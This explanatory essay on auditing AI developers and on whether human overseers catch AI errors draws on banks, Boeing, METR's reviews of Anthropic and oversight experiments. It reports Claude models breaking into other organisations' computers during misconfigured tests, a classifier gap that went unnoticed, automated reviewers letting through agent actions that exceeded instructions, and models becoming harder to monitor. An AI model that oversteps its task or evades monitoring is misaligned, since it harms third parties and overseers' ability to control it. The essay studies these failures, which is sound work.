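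Companies have a reason to keep risk teams and internal auditors separate, though they can be tempted to merge them because both check other people's work. The risk team answers to managers, who also want the product finished. Internal auditors report to the board, usually through its audit committee, because they may have to tell it that the chief executive ignored the risk team.

Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that leading developers should have internal auditors. Dangerous abilities can emerge in a model without anyone noticing, and it is hard to stop a model from causing harm once it is in use. A board that hears about risk only from managers may get too favourable a picture. Internal auditors could find controls that don't work, inform the board about risk more accurately, and receive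 complaints from employees who don't trust their managers.

A control can fail for a long time before anyone notices. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment of its own models, points out that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous use. The company hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and it lowered its past rating of its protection against known chemical and biological weapons. An auditor who regularly tried to get forbidden requests past the classifier might have found the gap in weeks, but only if the tests covered the part that had failed.

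Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its quality depends on the people who do it. The last limit may be the most serious at an AI developer, because someone who can tell whether a test for deception is any good could probably earn more by designing such tests.

### An internal audit, stage by stage

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, described how such an audit could work in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), borrowing methods from aerospace, medical devices and finance. Their audit runs while a team is still building its system, when auditors can see early versions and training data that outsiders rarely get. The company that sells the CV-ranking program could follow the audit's five stages before it releases a new version.

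The auditors begin with scoping, in which they compare the program's purpose with the principles the company claims to follow and ask who might suffer if the program went wrong. Next, in mapping, they find out who built each part and who can change it, interview those people, and start a list of possible failures with their causes and effects. Engineers call this kind of list a failure modes and effects analysis and have long used it for aircraft.

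In the third stage, the auditors collect documents, including a datasheet that describes the training data and a "model card" that reports how well the program performs for different groups. A missing document counts as a finding, since it suggests nobody did the work. The auditors then test the program by trying to make it fail, and rank the risks they find by likelihood and severity. In the last stage, which Raji and colleagues call reflection, the auditors compare the results with the concerns they identified during scoping, agree on repairs with the engineers, and write a report. They may conclude that the company shouldn't release the program.

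Suppose the testers submit 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the name of the university, and applicants with foreign degrees score nine points lower on average. The engineers find that the program doesn't recognise most foreign universities and treats those applicants as having no degree, so they add the missing names. The risk team sets a limit on how often the program may leave the education field blank, and an alarm that goes off when the program exceeds it.

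Before closing the finding, the auditors should repeat the test with universities the engineers haven't seen, because the repair may work only for the names in the first test. They should also ask whether earlier versions had the same fault and what the company will do about applicants it has already scored wrongly. A company may be reluctant to address those past errors, because it would have to tell customers that they turned away good people.

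### A finding at Anthropic

Incidents at Anthropic show the same process at a much larger scale. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company used an AI agent for the search to save time, and that the agent missed a set of transcripts. Staff found these in August while assembling material for METR, and discovered a fourth break-in, from January, among them.

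Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. The company notified everyone affected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

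The outside evaluator helped before examining anything, because the company had to gather its records to hand them over. But the fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months. The company also relied on Claude to search for misconduct by Claude. The search found the four known cases, which is reassuring, but four is a small sample for judging a search of this size. An internal auditor would want to plant more cases among the transcripts and count how many the search missed.

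### Banks and their models

American banks have used this approach the longest. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on the risk that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. Banks use models to set loan terms, detect fraud and estimate how much they could lose in a crisis.

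The central idea of SR 11-7 was "effective challenge", which it defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get them corrected. Challengers need incentives to criticise, which usually means being separate from the people who built the model. They also need the competence to understand the model and enough influence that someone acts on what they say. The guidance also told banks to list their models, check that the reasoning behind each one was sound, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. Internal audit had to assess whether the arrangement worked.

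Less than a year later, such a review failed at JPMorgan Chase. Traders in its London office were exceeding a risk limit, and the bank was about to adopt a new model that would roughly halve its estimate of how much they could lose. According to the *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force* (2013), the reviewers approved the model in January 2012 under pressure to finish quickly. The model ran on spreadsheets that required someone to paste in data by hand, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The bank lost about $6 billion on the trades that year.

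JPMorgan had a separate review team, but the reviewers lacked the influence to make the traders wait. Nothing suggests that they couldn't understand the spreadsheet. One failure doesn't show that SR 11-7 did no good, since nobody counts the bad models that reviewers stopped. The guidance's effect is also hard to estimate because it applied to all large banks at once, leaving no similar group to compare them with.

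The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve expects it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance still covers testing, validation, monitoring and governance. But the OCC bulletin that announced it, *Model Risk Management* (2026), explains that the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for not complying.

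The second change is smaller than it sounds. The accounting firm KPMG notes that supervisors can still criticise a bank if weak risk management is connected to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. But they can no longer object to a weak review before it leads to anything worse, which is when effective challenge is most useful.

Excluding agents has odd results. A bank might use an ordinary statistical model to score loan applicants and an agent to collect their documents and recommend a decision. The guidance covers the scoring model, a kind bankers have understood for decades, but not the agent. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a post by a company that sells to banks, points to a footnote under which a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance excludes. An opinion article in American Banker criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to solve the problem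 themselves.

The agencies had reason to be cautious. Validation under the old guidance began with checking whether a model's reasoning was sound, and nobody can yet do that for a large language model as they can for a credit-scoring model. In April the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future", but it isn't clear that they have. Even if they have, a request is only a first step in gathering opinions, so banking, the industry with the most practice in auditing models, still has no specific federal guidance on auditing agents.

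### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading developer should let outside evaluators work among its staff. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The next month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a team from METR access like an employee's. The company wants evaluators to hold no shares in it, and argues that they can see evidence that would be unsafe or commercially damaging to publish.

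In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report. Readers who saw only METR's verdict would not have learned how poorly Anthropic had supported its claim.

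The next assessment, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), divides its argument about misaligned models into eight claims and includes a review by Claude. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave an outside opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's internal version of the report. They thought the report was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and they gave less credit to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

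METR's November reviews drew on much more information. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed employees about fifteen times and examined internal data. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

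This bore on a promise in Anthropic's safety policy, which sets an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the company's public and private statements. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate of just under two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

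On November 10, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Outsiders can't tell whether METR's review prompted the statement, but the timing suggests that an audit can matter without a regulator behind it.

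Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose this removal, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

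Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and would accept the redactions in order to have it, but suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. This seems a reasonable compromise, because Anthropic's worry about competitors doesn't apply to a legislative committee that can keep a document confidential.

### New York City's hiring audits

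METR's reviews involve a willing company and a capable auditor, whereas New York City made audits compulsory for employers that use certain automated hiring tools. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

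The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. The law doesn't set a minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.7 can publish it and keep using the tool, though the figure might help someone sue under discrimination law.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster and colleagues tested how many employers obeyed the law. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job applicants would, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because some may not have used such tools. And the city's rules cover a tool only if its output outweighs every other factor in the decision or can overrule a human's conclusion. An employer can therefore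 decide that it needs no audit because its recruiters have the last word, and nobody outside can tell whether they do. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because the absence of a report doesn't show whether an employer obeyed the law.

The city did little to check whether companies complied, and waiting for complaints was a poor way to find violations. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) that the responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

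New York's experience is stronger evidence against badly designed audit laws than against audits. The city let employers decide whether the law applied to them, and then rarely checked. A better law could require every large employer to report which hiring tools it uses and how, including those it considers exempt, much as the EU makes providers register systems that they have exempted from its high-risk duties. False reports would be an offence that an inspector could prove.

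### Auditors who depend on the audited

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects Amodei's comparison with banking. A bank supervisor works for the government and the bank can't send it away, but Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR whenever it likes. METR has about 35 employees and acknowledges that some of them have friends at the companies they evaluate. It refuses payment from developers but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a great deal.

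METR's published criticism of Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the idea that METR is too friendly to be useful. METR also disclosed that one member of the November team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Gyges's objection about authority is stronger, because Anthropic dropped a planned check and METR noted that criticising redactions could lose it access to companies in future.

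An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the source of an auditor's pay can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for a randomly chosen group of factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). The regulator assigned each auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a common fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and auditors later earned more for accuracy.

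Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. Under the new one, they were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that exceeded the limit, and the factories responded by polluting less. AI would be harder to audit this way, because an eleven-week investigation is harder to repeat than a smoke measurement. But a regulator could still choose the auditors, pay them from a levy on developers and have a second team repeat part of the work. The FRONTIER Act provides for audits and verification bodies.

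Independence doesn't help if the auditor has nothing definite to check. An accountant can check a company's books against an accounting standard, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI developers' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks that outside investigators should for now produce evidence as scientists do, and publish as much of it as they can. Other developers could then copy what works, and outside scientists could judge how well the investigators had done. Publication would also make it harder for a company to pick lenient investigators. Six weeks later, the November redactions left readers to trust METR's judgement on the same points that Cotra wanted them to judge for themselves.

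Vague claims also encourage paper compliance, in which a firm produces every document the law requires and changes nothing. A regulator can make this harder by asking for test results as well as test procedures. It might plant a fault and time how long the firm takes to notice it, or pick an old finding and ask to see the repair. Since 2002, American law has required the chief executives and finance directors of listed companies to certify their financial reports and vouch for the controls behind them, with criminal penalties for knowingly false certificates. A legislature could create a similar personal incentive for the head of an AI developer by requiring them to certify the firm's controls.

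### Boeing

Aviation is the clearest warning about letting a firm check itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long lacked the staff to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers do much of the work. Boeing had selected employees examine designs on the agency's behalf while on its payroll. The reason was that the company's engineers knew the aircraft best, and supporters of the fourth position make the same argument about AI.

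Boeing's 737 MAX had software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. Faulty readings set off the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the US House transportation committee, found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and had considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of these employees who replied had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what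 would happen if they reported it.

By the standards of SR 11-7, these employees had the competence to challenge the design but lacked good incentives and enough influence. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts after Boeing objected, so moving the work to the government wouldn't have been enough to solve the problem. An agency that leaves the detailed work to a company for years may also lose the staff who could tell when the company is wrong. This danger is greater for AI, because most governments would be delegating work they have never done.

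Congress kept the system of delegation, but in December 2020 it required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and barred Boeing's managers from interfering with them. The FAA had already taken back the final safety check on each new 737 MAX in 2019, and it did the same for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025, it began letting Boeing issue some of the safety certificates for these planes again, in alternate weeks, while FAA inspectors handled the rest.

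## Whether human overseers catch the errors

A Boeing test pilot needed more than ten seconds to respond to the 737 MAX's software, though federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four. Every rule that relies on a human reviewer depends on a similar assumption about what people can do. The EU AI Act lists the abilities an overseer must have, but someone with all of them can still miss an error. Psychologists have studied how often people miss errors since the mid-twentieth century, and they now run the same kind of test on people who supervise AI agents.

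### Why watching a machine is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in factories and power plants. Engineers automate a job partly because they think people are unreliable, and then leave people the tasks that couldn't be automated, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Experiments have found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but this doesn't help much because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

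Taking over from an automated system is hard because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator who has only monitored a plant for some time may no longer be skilled at running it, yet has to step in just when something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. People who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but nobody has that time in an emergency. Bainbridge also reported a worry that early automated plants depended on staff who had once run them manually, and that the next generation would lack those skills. Hospitals may now depend in the same way on radiologists who trained before AI.

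The most serious difficulty would remain even if operators stayed alert and kept their skills. A firm installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors and works faster, the operator can't follow it in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

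The argument applies to some AI systems much more than others. A lawyer can easily look up a case that a chatbot cites to check that it exists. But when a program scores a job applicant 72, the recruiter has no correct score to compare it with.

### Oversight as an excuse

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". Few discussed evidence on whether people could do what the policy required, and most of those that did expressed doubts.

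The evidence Green collected suggests that people sometimes trust algorithms too much and sometimes too little. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges using software that estimates a defendant's risk often overrode its recommendations to release people and kept them in jail. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In earlier experiments, which Green and Yiling Chen published in 2019, an algorithm's advice could make people's predictions more accurate, but people were usually wrong about when to depart from it.

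Green's second complaint is that requiring human oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. The supreme courts of Wisconsin and Indiana allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing because judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them. If judges don't use that freedom to correct the scores, the safeguard makes a faulty tool lawful without improving it. The oversight requirement also lets agencies and software companies blame the official who made the final decision, as Elish had warned.

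Green would replace this safeguard with institutional review in two stages. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions would first have to explain in writing why the algorithm suited the task, and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight would work. The agency would then publish its explanation, and could not use the algorithm until the proposal had passed a public, democratic review. Agencies could not use a tool that violated fundamental rights, even with human supervision.

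This would be slow, and the reviewing body might know no more about human attention than the agency did. Evidence from one office also may not apply to another with a heavier caseload. But one clear advantage of the proposal over the policies in Green's survey is that somebody would have to measure whether the reviewers improve the decisions.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. A reviewer catches and corrects a share *h* of those errors, but also wrongly overrides a share *f* of the decisions that were right. The share of decisions that end up wrong is

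e × (1 − h) + (1 − e) × f.

If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the reviewer helps only when this is less than *e*, which means that

h × e > f × (1 − e).

If a system is wrong 2% of the time and a reviewer catches half of its errors, then in 1,000 decisions the system makes 20 errors and the reviewer corrects ten. But the reviewer also checks the 980 correct decisions, and wrongly overriding ten of them cancels the benefit. Review therefore reduces errors only if the reviewer wrongly overrides less than about 1% of correct decisions. A reviewer who wrongly overrides 3% adds about 29 errors, leaving about 39 instead of the original 20.

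The table gives the results for three systems checked by the same reviewer, who catches half of all errors and wrongly overrides 3% of correct decisions.

| System's error rate | Errors per 1,000 without the reviewer | Errors per 1,000 with the reviewer | *f* must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 77 | 5.6% |
| 2% | 20 | 39 | 1.0% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 32 | 0.25% |

The reviewer improves results with the poor system but worsens them with the better ones. If a company keeps improving its software but not its reviewers, the reviewers can therefore start to do more harm than good, and the company won't notice unless it counts wrong overrides as well as missed errors. Bainbridge made the related point that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

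In practice the two mistakes are seldom equally harmful. A radiologist who takes a second look at a healthy brain loses a few minutes, while a missed haemorrhage can kill. If a missed error does harm *M* and a wrong override does harm *W*, the reviewer helps when h × e × M is greater than f × (1 − e) × W. For the system that is wrong 2% of the time, the reviewer in the table helps if a missed error is at least three times as harmful as a wrong override.

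That justifies many human reviewers, particularly those whose only power is to stop something dangerous. It is a weaker justification for having judges and recruiters review decisions, because their wrong overrides can jail someone who should have gone free or reject someone who should have had the job. A legislature might still want a human to make such decisions so that someone is accountable, but it should know how much accuracy would be lost.

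### People checking a chatbot

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from which we can estimate both *h* and *f*. The researchers recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. Participants first answered alone, then questioned an OpenAI chatbot for as long as they liked and could change their answers. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot's direct answer was right for exactly three of each person's four, and told participants that the chatbot was right most of the time but not always.

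Participants got 55% of the questions right alone and 71% after talking to the chatbot. They would have got 75% right by copying its direct answers. The chatbot's direct answer was wrong on 192 questions, and participants answered 72 of these correctly, so *h* was about 38%. Their overall score implies that they got about 18% of the other questions wrong, so *f* was about 18%. Because 25% of the chatbot's direct answers were wrong, *f* would have had to be below 12.5% for participants' checking to help. The 38% slightly overstates how well they caught errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the chatbot gave the correct answer during the conversation.

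Half of the participants read the chatbot's arguments for both answers before they began. This made them more accurate when the chatbot's direct answer was wrong, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall. Telling participants about a possible £6 bonus didn't significantly improve overall accuracy either.

Recchia and colleagues ran a second study to test whether more time and better sources would help. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list got 73% right, and those without it got 74%. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

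These results fit an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, published in 2024, which combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while people who created content with AI tended to gain. The combination usually beat both when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better.

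The models in all these experiments are far behind those of late 2026, and most of Recchia and colleagues' participants knew little about the subjects. A better model might explain itself in ways that are easier to check. But it would also make fewer errors, so the person checking it would have to do better to meet the break-even condition.

### People supervising a coding agent

A programmer who supervises an agent can run the code and see what it does. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is enough to catch errors. In the study, 36 people completed six short Python tasks with an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed the automatic checks, with a comment that pointed to the fault. In the remaining two it passed the checks but contained a defect, and the researchers had warned participants that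 the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Their confidence was nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so asking them how sure they were would have done little to help a manager identify the misses.

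In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed the error, they had made at least one check beyond the compulsory one. Many simply reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning an example without a refund would never reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of these they looked at it and didn't see what it meant.

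Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that people don't learn to supervise agents just by using them. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they noticed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious fault, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the effect is real, it would make reliable systems harder to oversee, because most of their errors will come after a long run of correct outputs.

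The tasks were short, and the researchers had planted the defects, some of which were much harder to spot than others. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another. The 39% average therefore may not apply to other code.

### People approving an agent's actions

Participants in that experiment knew that their job was to deliver working code. Ordinary users of an agent often have the duller job of approving its commands one at a time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. This isn't necessarily careless, since most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they seem to read plans more carefully than commands.

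To find out whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 testers to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once testers had answered 50 or more requests.

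Anthropic's automated reviewer, a separate AI classifier, blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers had caught only six of those. Adding human approval to the automated review would therefore have blocked six more dangerous commands, less than 1% of the total.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making automated review the default, which also makes its product more convenient. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, whereas a programmer with access to an employer's customer database might read more carefully. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. But users choose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

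The experiment with testers measured how many dangerous commands people caught, but not how many harmless ones they refused. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives both rates for the automated reviewer. The reviewer let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. If both mistakes are equally bad, the reviewer helps only when more than about one action in 200 is harmful. If only one in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer is still worthwhile as long as a harmful action is at least about five times as bad as a needless block. It is probably far worse than that, since a blocked agent usually finds another way to do the job, while a deleted database may be impossible to recover.

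The post also shows how hard it is to reduce missed harmful actions and needless blocks together. The reviewer works in two stages. The quick first stage alone let through only 6.6% of harmful actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a slower second check of whatever the first stage flagged cut needless blocks to 0.4% but let more harmful actions through. Human reviewers presumably face the same trade-off when their managers tell them to be more suspicious.

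Anthropic concedes that its automated reviewer is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. For everyone else, automation moves the person further from the agent and raises Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm has failed. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so oversight that catches misbehaviour today, whether by people or software, may miss it in the next model.

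### Experts doing their own work

Most of these experiments used people who were not doing their normal jobs, which may exaggerate the problem. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks they had no stake in and knew nothing about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Other studies used people with relevant expertise, such as medical students, but gave them work unlike their own, such as labelling articles by topic.

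Three of the studies that found automation bias tested experts on tasks they actually perform, and found much weaker bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on such tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche infer that much of the automation bias in the literature may come from participants who had no reason to check properly.

This is good news for the hospital with the head-scan tool, where the radiologist is an expert who cares about the patient. It is less reassuring for the recruiter with 400 rankings a day, whose working conditions are closer to those of the online workers. The sample of studies is small, and experts differ from online workers in both knowledge and motivation, so it isn't clear which matters more. Weak bias also doesn't guarantee a low error rate. The judges in Green's survey were experts doing their own work, and they readily departed from the software's advice,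 but often made worse decisions when they did.

### Air defence crews

Air defence is a hard test of expert oversight, because trained crews operate the systems with lives at stake. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 systems that detect and shoot down aircraft or missiles, and examines several accidents. Bode and Watts found that as manufacturers automated more of the work, crews went from controlling the weapon to supervising it. In automatic mode, several short-range systems take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it, which leaves an operator almost no time to consider whether to stop the system.

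On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a highly automated combat system. Its crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain decided to fire about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. His crew had told him that the aircraft was descending, as an attacking fighter might, but the Aegis display showed that it was climbing.

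The system may have contributed to this mistake. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number, and the old number now belonged to an American naval aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain didn't know about the change, and none of the senior officers checked the altitude on the display. The nearby frigate USS *Sides* received the same radar data but did not have Aegis. Its captain decided that the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter and held his fire.

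Some analysts say the *Vincennes* crew trusted the machine too little, since they overlooked correct information on their own screens. Bode and Watts put more weight on how the people and the machine worked together. The crew had never used Aegis in combat, several senior members were uncomfortable with it, and they had four minutes to make sense of a large amount of data. Training them only to be suspicious of automation would not have helped.

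In 2014 a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. The launcher was apparently operating without its usual separate radar and command vehicles. Its crew would have seen the target's height but little to indicate what it was, and some experts think they mistook it for a military transport aircraft. The crew could have chosen not to fire, but they lacked the information they needed to recognize that they shouldn't.

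Bode and Watts conclude that an operator must understand the surrounding situation, how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, and must be able to question the system's output. They want international law to require these conditions, along with the power to abort an attack. They warn that training is necessary but will not be enough.

The cases they chose are disasters, so we can't use them to estimate how often air defence crews make mistakes. Much of the relevant information is also secret, and nobody publishes a list of the times a crew correctly held fire, as the captain of the *Sides* did.

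### Cars without a supervisor

Self-driving car makers met the same problem on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Uber was paying a safety driver to watch the road and take over if necessary. The driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was plainly at fault, but Bainbridge would have expected anyone to do badly at watching the road when the car almost never needed help.

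Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, by contrast, shifts responsibility for the driving from the person in the seat to a company. Once the government has authorised a car to drive itself, that person can't be prosecuted for the way it drives while the self-driving feature is on. In some cars the person must stay fit to take over but doesn't have to pay constant attention. The car must alert them when they need to take over, give them enough time, and deal safely with the situation if they don't respond. In 2025 ministers planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

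Removing the supervisor makes sense only if the car drives well enough alone. The Act's goal is for such cars to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. The best-known evidence comes from Waymo, which carries passengers in American cities with nobody in the driving seat. Its researchers compared 56.7 million miles of this driving, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas, and reported 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury.

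This is a large difference, though the figures come from the company and are nearly two years old. They also cover only the places where Waymo chose to operate. The distance was too short to draw strong conclusions about deaths, because American roads have only slightly more than one death per 100 million miles driven.

This argument for removing the overseer applies to few other AI systems. A crash is easy to recognise and count, so a car company can build a safety record that outsiders can check. When a hiring program rejects a good applicant, usually nobody finds out. The developer would need another way to measure the program's errors, such as statistical monitoring, before claiming that it was safer without a recruiter.

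### When oversight has worked

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four requirements for an effective overseer that Sterz and colleagues proposed. The person needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own behaviour (which exhaustion or drink can take away), and the intention to do the job well. A stop button provides only the power to intervene, but the experiments give some idea of how an employer could provide the rest.

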